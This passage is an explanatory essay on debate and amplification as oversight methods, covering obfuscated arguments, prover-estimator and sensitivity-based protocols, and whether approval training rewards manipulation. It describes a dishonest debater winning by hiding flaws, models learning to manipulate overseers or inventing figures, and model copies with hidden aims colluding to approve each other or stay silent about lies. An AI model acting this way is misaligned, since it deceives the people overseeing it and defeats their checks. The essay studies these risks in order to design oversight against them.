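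The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, they had made more than 20 claims and still had much of the work to do. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are right. Whether the argument is honest or misleading, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere.

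If the judge accepts every argument that Bob can't refute, Alice wins with an obfuscated one. If the judge rejects them all, Bob can defeat honest arguments by claiming that they contain a mistake he can't find. Calling such debates a draw doesn't solve the problem either, because a dishonest debater could then use obfuscation to force a draw, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out. Barnes considered this as worrying as a dishonest win, because a method that nearly always ends in a draw is useless.

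This can happen with ordinary evidence, as in the drug question. Suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 studies support the drug. Li and colleagues note that Bob then has to check all 50, because a single false entry would overturn the result. He might know from a statistical test that at least one of the 50 is fraudulent, but not which one.

A debate about counting primes can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, Bob beat Alice because he knew the true count for every part of the range. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate most larger ones. Suppose both debaters know the true total for one large range, and Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She spreads the error evenly each time she splits the range. After ten halvings there are 1,024 small ranges, and only about 8 of them contain a mistake. Bob has to guess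 which half to challenge at every step, so his chance of reaching a mistake is less than 1%.

### A factor that nobody can locate

Suppose Alice claims that a number N with about 600 digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong without finding either factor. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of the same idea, is fast even for numbers as long as N. Factoring such a number is much harder, and the security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on that difficulty.

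Alice defends her claim that a number is prime by dividing up its possible factors. A number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root, so for 91 she would have to claim that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Bob would challenge the second claim and point to 7.

For N, she makes the same two claims about two enormous ranges. Bob knows that one claim is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range and find the factor after about 1,000 steps. Choosing the right half every time is therefore as hard as factoring N, and Bob can only guess. He has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row, and he would need about 1,000 right guesses in a row to get down to a single number.

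Cross-examination doesn't help because Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. A saved copy of her will consistently say that neither range contains a factor, just as she did in the debate.

Bob can instead give his own argument by presenting the test and a proof that it works. Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake she can't find, which is the same complaint Bob made about her argument. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The judge could probably see that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring N, so Alice's failure to find a mistake would count against her.

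They worried more about subjects where the judge can't make that comparison. Barnes told Filan that an argument about forces might look suspicious in a mechanics problem, because arguments about energy are usually simpler. On a question about quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. An expert might recognise the trick from having solved many similar problems, but can't easily pass that experience on to a judge in a debate.

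### Debaters with limited power

This difficulty doesn't arise in the earlier PSPACE result, which is based on the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob would factor N and challenge the right range every time. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to be that powerful. They had hoped that a model's learned shortcuts would let it find mistakes in arguments far too large to write out, but they came to see this as too optimistic.

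If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the problems that debate can reliably settle shrink from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to a class called MA. A problem is in MA if it has a proof of manageable length that a checker can verify quickly, possibly using random sampling. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge understands. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also treats the PSPACE result as a tempting but inadequate guide to what people could supervise, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

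*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how much less efficient this makes debate. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person can judge each step only after the model has expanded it into 1,000 simpler ones. The complete argument would have a million steps. In a debate, Alice could write out the original 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob chooses, for a total of 2,000. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, Bob may have to go through all million.

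The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can know what she claims to know. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she bluffs, he can prove it. This works only if Bob can invent questions that look exactly like the real ones but whose answers he already knows, and for some problems he can't. For example, some functions scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives a particular output, Bob can make a test question by choosing an input and computing its output, but he can't do this when the output is fixed in advance.

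A commenter asked why Alice couldn't just say she doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against her only if Bob's question could be shown to be about as hard as the original, and the researchers didn't know how to formalise that. Later protocols instead limit how far one false subclaim can change the answer.

It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that they emerged naturally in the human debates and suggests that debaters may tend towards them in some settings. Barnes was more cautious in the interview with Filan. She said that the team had made a number of these arguments and concluded that people could probably get good at making them with practice. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought that they might be possible only in special circumstances, since the liar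 has to spread the error over many claims without contradicting themselves. But a trained model may be better at this than a person, so experiments with human debaters could easily understate the problem.

### Does amplification have the same weakness?

Barnes argued briefly in the comments on *Debate update* that the problem also affects amplification. An overseer might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and can't always tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding all of it.

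For example, suppose an overseer splits the question of whether N is prime into 1,024 smaller ones, each about whether a particular range of numbers up to the square root of N contains a factor. Only one range does, and the model has no way to find out which. If it answers "no" every time, it will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024, but the overseer will combine the answers correctly and wrongly conclude that N is prime. Voting doesn't help, because every copy of the model answers "no" to every question. Restricting what each copy reads doesn't help either, because none of the messages contains an attack.

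An honest overseer would be unlikely to split the question this way when a quick test is available, but Alice has a strong incentive to. Amplification therefore has some protection as long as a trustworthy person chooses the subquestions. However, that person may not know which subquestions the model can answer, and a model that has taken over the splitting might learn to favour splits that lead to answers people like. Training the Questioner as an adversary wouldn't solve this because, like Bob, the Questioner would have to find the one wrong answer among 1,024.

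Amplification may have one advantage. A model that answers "I don't know" can prompt the overseer to split the question differently, while a debater who admits to not knowing where a flaw is may lose the debate. But the model has to detect when it lacks the answer, and training has to reward it for reporting this. If trainers only compare its answers with the correct ones, it will do very well by always answering "no".

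## Can the rules limit how far one false subclaim can change the answer?

The rules of a debate can deal with obfuscated arguments either by making Alice write out the whole argument, so that Bob can check every step, or by barring her from using arguments in which too much depends on a single subclaim.

### Writing everything out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can't get stuck as he did with the 600-digit number N, because he can check the steps one by one until he finds the false one. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge does far less. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited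 computing power.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's plan tells her to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When she leaves one out, she states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say it is comes close enough to 3/4.

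Tiny errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no single probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so for an argument with a million steps the protocol saves work only if K is well below 1,000. Their theorem also leaves out some large constants. With the numbers in the published protocol and K = 1, raters would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs like this, so a practical version could probably use far fewer answers.

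Alice has more work to do, since she has to write everything down. To defend a large computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Debate was attractive because it let the debaters skip most of this explanation.

### Bob gives probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten again, but changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now called the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate goes like this:

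1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks the subclaim to debate next, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that one.
5. When the remaining claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

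Alice starts with a small reward, which is larger the more likely Bob thinks her answer is. In each round, a simple calculation shows how likely the current claim would be if Bob's estimates for the subclaims were right. If this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference; otherwise, she loses. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor every round.

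To see what happens to an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice again claims that N is prime. Bob runs the quick test and puts the probability at 0%. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of them does, but he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and gives a 0% chance that all ten are true. That 0% matches his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

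She then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Suppose the judge can settle that claim directly and the stake is one point. Nine times out of ten the range contains no factor, and Alice gains 0.1 points. One time in ten it does, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she says that 90% is too high, her average gain is also zero. In an ordinary debate, Bob had to find the factor to win, but here he only has to be honest that he doesn't know where it is. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code in which a programmer has put all the logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't point to them, and most likely neither can the programmer. The reviewer can still say that the code probably doesn't work.

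Bob's estimates protect him only if he knows what Alice knows. If she knew which range contained the factor, she could pick that range, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9 points, even though this would expose her lie. In the comments on the post, Irving wrote that Bob should be a model similar to Alice, with access to her thoughts or everything she has read. If Alice is a stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

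### What the proofs guarantee

Theorists call a protocol sound if lying doesn't pay, and complete if honesty does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves both, under different conditions.

For soundness, the paper shows that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward from wrong answers close to zero and doesn't require much more computing power than she has. This holds even if nobody can answer her subclaims.

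Completeness means that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the resulting estimate for the conclusion is off by at most ρε. A low ρ makes the argument robust to small errors that could make an argument with a high ρ collapse.

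Honest Alice needs stability because Bob can use her trick against her. Suppose N is prime and Bob falsely puts the probability at 0%. Alice splits the problem into the same ten ranges, and he again says 90% for each. He is completely wrong about N but only ten percentage points off on each range, so when she correctly says that 90% is too low, she gains only a tenth of the stake. If the stakes rise tenfold each round, that tenth makes up for what she lost at the start. With 1,000 ranges, the stakes would have to rise a thousandfold.

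In general, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, and honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. For three levels and ρ = 10, that is 1/10,000. So a high ρ makes the reward for honesty too small to train on, but lying still brings no advantage. The paper describes stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

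The soundness proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The proof builds Bob by repeatedly looking for a way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, then correcting them. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. That factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

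The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

### An error in the original version

A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the 2025 paper. In the original protocol, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim in turn. After each estimate, a random draw determined whether to treat that subclaim as true, and his next estimate could depend on the result. Alice then challenged one of these estimates. The revised proof instead uses Bob's overall probability for each subclaim.

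The change suggests that the problem came from making Bob treat a simulated draw as real. In the example with ten ranges, suppose the draw puts the factor in range 4. Since there is only one factor, Bob then has to say that range 5 is certain not to contain it. But the real chance that range 5 doesn't contain it is still 90%, so Alice can say that Bob's 100% is too high and gain 0.1 points on average, without knowing anything about where the factor is.

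The original definition of stability had a related weakness. For the main theorem, it required the estimate for the conclusion to move by less than half as much as the estimates for the subclaims. No argument can meet that standard if Bob's errors can occur together. On the drug question, he could claim a 10% chance that a decisive group of studies are all wrong. That lowers his estimate for each of those studies, and for the conclusion, by ten points. In the revised version, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims.

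### An attempt to train it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages, using Llama models with between one and eight billion parameters. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample transcript, the prover split claims into loosely related statements, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

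Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. The experiment doesn't establish that. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and the larger AI models acting as final judge gave noisy verdicts. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on those verdicts instead of using the protocol's own reward. They never tested whether a prover could get away with an obfuscated argument, because training failed before that became an issue.

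### Measuring how much depends on each subclaim

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's estimates with a calculation. Their protocol measures how sensitive Alice's argument is and selects the subclaims for Bob to check. The measure, called fractional block sensitivity, comes from the theory of how many parts of an input an algorithm has to read. It equals ρ in the revised definition of stability.

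Suppose Alice has answered all her subclaims. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. If she says that 66 of the 99 drug studies are favourable, her answers on any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves 49 favourable studies, one short of a majority.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines fractional block sensitivity as the largest total weight that can be assigned to the sensitive blocks. Each block's weight must be zero or more, and for any single answer, the weights of the blocks containing it must add up to at most 1.

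This is a linear program, a problem of finding the best set of numbers within simple limits, and every linear program has a mirror image with the same solution. In the mirror image, the weights go on the answers. Every sensitive block must contain answers with a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to make the total over all answers as small as possible. For the drug, each of the 66 favourable studies gets a weight of 1/17. The 33 unfavourable ones get zero, because reversing those would only strengthen Alice's conclusion. The total is

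ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9.

The weights on the answers also show where to look for mistakes. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a checker that looks up each part of an input with a probability equal to that part's weight, and raises an objection if it finds any disagreement. Bob has a similar job in the new protocol, but picks only one subclaim at a time.

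### Catching a lie by sampling

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator and an upper limit for ρ. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each of them. Her answers must add up to the conclusion she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.

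After d rounds, the judge answers the one remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

If Alice's original answer is false, some of her answers to the subclaims must also be false, since correct answers would lead to the correct conclusion. Reversing all her false answers would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. By the rule for the weights, this block has a weight of at least 1, while all the answers together weigh at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

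If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that the judge is looking at a false answer is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^(−d).

Bob only needs to understand how the answers combine, not which of them are false. An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer the subclaims and keep ρ below the limit. A single loss by Alice is therefore enough to expose a lie, and trainers can run the same debate as often as they like.

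Honesty is also a better strategy here than in prover-estimator debate. Each debater can follow the honest instructions without adapting to the other, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average.

### How many runs the drug question takes

Suppose each study splits into 99 smaller questions, and each of those splits into 99 smaller ones, making three levels. The table covers the case where Alice's answers have the same margin at every level.

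| What Alice claims | False answers needed to change the result | ρ | ρ³ | Runs needed to catch a lie with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 59 | 174 |
| 55 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | 770 | 2,300 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | 374,000 |
| All 99 hold, and all of them must | 1 | 99 | 970,000 | 2.9 million |

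In the first row, each run has at least a 1 in 58.5 (1.7%) chance of catching a lie. The chance that 174 runs all miss it is at most 0.983¹⁷⁴, or about 5%. The full tree has 99³, or about 970,000, questions at the bottom, and the judge has to answer only 174 of them. In the last row, random sampling takes three times as many answers as there are questions, so checking every question would be quicker.

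These figures are for a Bob who has no idea where the lie is. Honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, so he can ignore the weights if he has some idea where the lie is. If he can recognise the false answer at every level, he can catch a lying Alice in a single run.

The two sides of an "all must hold" question also have very different values of ρ. If Alice claims that all 99 studies are sound, ρ is 99. If she claims that they aren't all sound because study 41 is flawed, only the answer about study 41 matters, so Bob goes straight to it and ρ is 1.

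### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that every protocol of this kind needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements. They make the task as easy as possible by letting an honest Bob work with the judge and showing both the whole tree of subclaims from the start.

Suppose Bob and the judge plan to ask m questions. Some questions at the bottom of the tree are more likely to come up than others. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always some sensitive block that they have a chance of at most m/ρ^d of touching. Now suppose human judges would give the opposite answers to the questions in that block and the same answers everywhere else. The correct conclusion would be different, but Bob and the judge would see exactly the same thing and couldn't tell the two cases apart unless one of their m questions fell inside the block.

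For the first row of the table, this means no protocol that always accepts honest answers can catch 95% of lies with fewer than 56 judgements. The sampling protocol needs 174, so a better protocol could reduce that number by a factor of about three at most.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box. Some results in complexity theory get around limits like this by using the inner workings of the computation they check, but nobody can inspect human judgement that way. Li and colleagues think that some other way of relaxing the assumption might lead to better protocols. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that the same sort of stability also helps without a second debater. The guarantee doesn't rely on Bob being able to answer anything himself, so another open question is how to use what he knows.

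### Arguments that are true but too delicate

The limit on ρ rules out good arguments as well as bad ones. With a limit of 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 favourable studies. If the true number is 60, the drug works by the agreed rule, but an honest Alice loses because ρ is 60/11, or about 5.5. Raising the limit to 10 would let her defend any count of 55 or more, but trainers would then have to allow for ρ³ = 1,000 and run about 3,000 debates instead of about 190.

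Li and colleagues call this a very natural restriction. They argue that people should distrust an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece is a matter of fuzzy human judgement. That seems fair for the drug question. A majority of 50 to 49 is weak evidence, and medical reviewers already test whether a conclusion still holds when they drop individual studies.

These rules are much less convincing for arguments in which every step has to be right. A mathematical proof with one false step proves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that have lost millions because of a misplaced comma in a contract or a law. An AI system that checks a contract for such mistakes has to claim that every clause is correct, which is the sort of claim these rules don't allow.

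Barnes, who helped discover the obfuscated arguments problem, made this point in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading and didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. For Barnes, the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that were long and fragile. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would know where the flaw in an argument was, if it had one. Irving agreed with the comment.

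An honest debater can sometimes replace a fragile argument with a more robust one. If N is prime, Alice can run the Miller–Rabin test with 99 randomly chosen numbers instead of splitting the possible factors into ranges. A prime passes every time, while a number that isn't prime fails at least three quarters of the possible tests. If a majority of passes is enough to conclude that N is prime, 50 of her 99 results would have to be false to change the conclusion, so ρ is about 2. A computer can repeat any one of the tests for the judge.

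*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that the same approach works whenever every human judgement in an argument rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. Alice then backs each step with a majority vote among those pieces. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If a manufacturer has published one trial as six papers, one mistake produces six false answers, and the true ρ is higher than Bob calculates. Independence therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a false conclusion can look stable if the judge wrongly believes that the evidence is independent. It is still unknown whether most real questions have stable arguments.

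A limit on ρ also applies only to false answers. The human judge has to accept the way Alice splits the question, and the proof assumes that correct answers to her subclaims lead to the correct conclusion. If the split is misleading, like the earlier one that left out the placebo group, the conclusion can be false even when all 99 answers are true and ρ is low.

### If the judge gets the last question wrong

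All these proofs rely on the judge's answer to the final small question. In the sampling protocol, even rare mistakes matter, because honest Alice has to win every run. If the judge gets one final question in a hundred wrong, the chance that she loses at least once in 174 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁴, or about 83%.

Trainers could instead count how often Alice loses. She would lose 1% of the runs if she were honest and at least 2.7% if she lied. To tell these rates apart, trainers would need more runs and a good estimate of how often the judge makes mistakes. They could also ask several people each final question, which helps if those people's mistakes are random.

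It doesn't help if people share a bias. One commenter on the post imagined judges who always rate claims that sound negative as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she can lead the debate towards claims that trigger the bias. Bob then loses if he disagrees with the judge, and he also loses if he predicts the judge's biased answer, because that makes his estimates inconsistent. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a requirement separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether debate could cope with a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions.

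### What ρ implies for amplification

In his reply about biased judges, Irving described amplification and debate as two ways of getting the result of a huge computation without running all of it. For either to be safe, the full computation must stay safe when small parts of it change. He didn't connect this to fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues write only about debate. But the definition of ρ needs only a set of answers and a rule for combining them, so it seems reasonable to infer that ρ applies to amplification's aggregator too.

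Suppose each copy of the model has a 1% chance of giving a false answer, and the errors may occur together in any pattern. The probability that the overseer reaches the wrong conclusion is then at most ρ × 1%. This limit is 3.9% if 66 of 99 studies are really favourable, and 50% if only 50 are. If all 99 have to be favourable, and are, the limit is 99%. The 3.9% is a worst case that occurs only if the copies make their mistakes together.

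Each further level multiplies the bound by ρ. With three levels and ρ = 3.9, the answers at the bottom must be wrong less than 0.017% of the time to keep the final error rate below 1%. In the earlier example, the overseer made ten calls and any one of them could ruin the answer, so ρ was 10 and the failure rate grew about tenfold every cycle.

An overseer could use this before trusting an answer. If the count is 50 to 49, it makes sense to split the question differently or look for more evidence. If it is 66 to 33, the overseer could pick a few of the 66 favourable reports at random and have other copies work through them in detail, much like Bob's sampling but with nobody in Bob's role.

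The calculation needs an explicit rule for combining the answers, but in amplification a person often combines them by judgement. An overseer could approximate ρ by changing some of the answers and asking a fresh copy to combine them again. Changing them one at a time would miss the combined effect of the six papers that report the same trial. And if an attacker's phrase makes every copy that reads it report a benefit, the error rate on the affected studies is close to 100%, and multiplying that rate by ρ gives no useful limit.

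## Does training reward the models for manipulating people?

In amplification, developers can train the model to imitate the overseer's answers, which doesn't reward persuasion, or to win the overseer's approval, which does. Debate also rewards persuasion because the model is trained to beat an opponent, but the opponent is also rewarded for exposing misleading arguments.

### Imitation, approval and victory

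Suppose that after reading 99 reports on the drug, the overseer would write "It probably works, but most of the good evidence comes from three large trials." Under imitation, the model's error is the distance between its answer and this one, so a confident "It works" increases the error, however convincing it sounds. Under approval training, the model answers first and the overseer rates the answer. If the overseer gives the cautious answer seven out of ten and a confident, polished one nine, the model learns to sound confident.

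| Training signal | What earns reward | What happens to a false answer that people would believe | Who gains by exposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Matching the overseer's answer | It earns nothing unless the overseer also reached it | Nobody |
| Approval | A high rating from the overseer | It gets a high rating | Nobody |
| Debate | Beating the opponent | It wins unless the opponent refutes it | The opponent |

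Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, works out what each kind of amplification would produce with unlimited training. Imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of people, whom developers can at least choose and instruct. Approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of a person who is consulting another such model. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about the second tree, because any of its models might be gaming the ratings.

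Developers may still prefer approval, since people are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one. A model trained on approval can offer ideas that no overseer would have thought of, but it can also offer ideas that only sound good. Developers will notice if those fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, approval training will seem to work better than it does.

Hubinger mentions a version of approval that leads back to HCH. The overseer rates an answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it, so the model can't raise its rating by changing the overseer's mind. But this also removes most of the reason for using approval, because good ideas that the overseer wouldn't have had get low ratings.

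### Does debate train persuaders?

The case against debate is that its reward depends only on the verdict, so training reinforces any trick that works on the judge. Irving and colleagues expect that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, and suggest training another model to predict their verdicts. Debaters could then try an enormous number of tricks on the predictor, and people would see only a few of them. After training, a model with long practice at convincing people would also be talking to users with no opponent to contradict it.

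The argument for debate is that it rewards a trick only if the opponent can't counter it. Suppose that when nobody objects, the judge accepts a truthful argument 70% of the time and a misleading one 80% of the time. Approval training then favours the misleading argument. If objections reduce these figures to 60% and 30%, debate favours the truthful one. But if the misleading argument is obfuscated, meaning it has a flaw that neither debater can find, objections might reduce its success only to 75%, and debate would then reward misleading people too. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will vary by subject and judge.

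Imitation involves no opponent who would be rewarded for pointing out the overseer's blind spots, so the model learns them. If a planted passage in study 41 has corrupted the overseer's answer, the model learns the corrupted answer as it would any other. It also copies any persuasive habits the overseer has. Imitation gives the model no reason to invent new ways of manipulating people, but it doesn't protect against manipulation that has already affected the overseer.

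### Garrabrant and Shah on amplification

In early 2021, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued about these incentives on an online forum. Two years earlier, Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar had urged caution about AI designs that rely on models of people. Shah agreed that developers should avoid giving AI systems strong incentives to learn how to manipulate people, for instance by using AI for science and manufacturing instead of marketing. But he saw no conflict between this and using iterated amplification or debate, which developers can apply to many kinds of tasks. Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could think there was no conflict.

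Garrabrant and Shah concentrated on amplification, since debate was not their main disagreement. Garrabrant thought debate was much more about manipulation than amplification was, and Shah found the arguments that debate encourages manipulation neither obviously wrong nor obviously correct.

Garrabrant started from the point at which amplification stops changing the model, which is when

X = Amplify(H, X).

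Here the model gives the same answers as the human overseer does with the model's help. Suppose that their answers don't match yet. The model predicts that the overseer will give the drug a 70% chance of working, but the overseer, with the model's help, says 60%. The model could change its prediction to 60%, or it could change the help it gives so that the overseer says 70%. A process that searched directly for a match would reward either change. Ordinary imitation training makes only the first, because it treats the overseer's answer as a fixed target. Garrabrant accepted this, but suspected that over many cycles there might still be a little pressure on the model to change its help so that the overseer's answer matches its prediction.

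Hubinger describes a similar danger for a model that takes the consequences of its answers into account. Such a model might give simpler and less useful help, because a person who receives simpler help is easier to predict.

Garrabrant also argued that imitation gives a model an incentive to learn how to manipulate people, even if it gives the model no incentive to do so. To imitate people across a wide range of questions, a model has to predict them, and prediction is very similar to manipulation. For example, a model that can predict how an overseer will react to ten different wordings can produce a particular reaction just by picking the right wording. Shah agreed that the skills overlap, but thought the task mostly determines how much a model learns about people. A model trained to design better transistors will mainly learn about transistors, even with a human in the loop, while one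 trained for sales will learn about customers. Shah thought the same was true of debate.

To narrow down the disagreement, Shah brought up the first amplification experiments, in which a simple program took the overseer's place. Both agreed that the model couldn't manipulate the program, so training couldn't push it towards trying. Garrabrant still felt that there was "some weird counterfactual incentive" to manipulate the process, but couldn't say exactly what that meant. One reading is that the model would have gained by exploiting a weakness in the program if there had been one. Shah replied that incentives like this exist in any situation and don't matter in practice, because training never acts on them. Garrabrant agreed that they didn't affect what happened in those experiments.

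Shah's reply is convincing for a program with no weaknesses, but people have weaknesses. If a model trained on approval happens to try a wording that exploits one, its rating goes up and training reinforces the wording, so the incentive to manipulate is no longer counterfactual. A model trained to imitate a fixed target would get no reward for finding the same wording.

Shah then asked what would change if a person gave exactly the same feedback as the program. Garrabrant answered that nothing would change unless the model could work out that it was dealing with a person and ignored the training signal so that it could turn on its overseers later. In that case, Garrabrant added, people would probably have lost already.

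*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of a longer conversation between the two later that month. By then Garrabrant was less concerned with incentives than with what an overseer could learn by looking inside a model. He thought the overseer might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but saw no hope of telling a model that was honestly doing its part in amplification from one that was trying to manipulate the human. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder when the task is close to manipulation.

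They also explained why even a physics task could teach a model about people. Feedback on results alone may contain little information about human psychology, but if overseers also judge how the model reached the results, their feedback contains their ideas about good reasoning, and the model picks those up. Developers want feedback on reasoning for safety, and Garrabrant thought that a debate itself provides it. According to Shah's later summary, the main argument against avoiding human models is that developers would have to give up human oversight of the model's reasoning, and that oversight might make AI a lot safer.

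### Does the overseer know what the model knows?

An overseer can reward good answers only if it can recognise them, which may require information that only the model has. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the task of giving the overseer this information. The overseer has to understand all the information the model has that is relevant to judging its answer.

An overseer who is more capable than the model can still reward it for making things up. Suppose a model summarises a medical study and invents the number of patients who dropped out. An overseer with 99 assistants may know far more about medicine than the model does, but the invented number looks ordinary. If the overseer rates the summary on its appearance, they will reward the invention, but if they can see how the model arrived at the number, they will find that it didn't come from the study.

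Security amplification, Christiano's method of making a group harder to attack than its members, can't replace informed oversight. One reason is the amount of computation it needs. If every overseer consults ten copies, ten rounds without distillation take 10¹⁰ calls to answer one question. Distilling after each round keeps the number at ten, but every distillation trains a new model, and the overseer has to know whether that model is behaving well. Security amplification therefore depends on informed oversight to be practical. It also deals with a different threat, attacks on the reader. The invented number isn't such an attack, so splitting the summary into small pieces wouldn't make anyone more likely to notice it.

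In amplification, the overseer can use the previous model to help inspect the new one. Hubinger notes that this makes the overseer at least as strong as whatever the new model learned to imitate. The new model could still end up stronger than that, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Even a stronger overseer could lose if hiding deception is easier than finding it. In debate, Bob is a copy of Alice and knows roughly what she knows, so he is well placed to provide the missing information, but only if he is willing.

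### Copies that cooperate

Suppose the model already has aims its developers don't know about. In amplification, the copies that help inspect the next model might approve one that shares those aims. In debate, Alice might lie and Bob might choose not to point it out.

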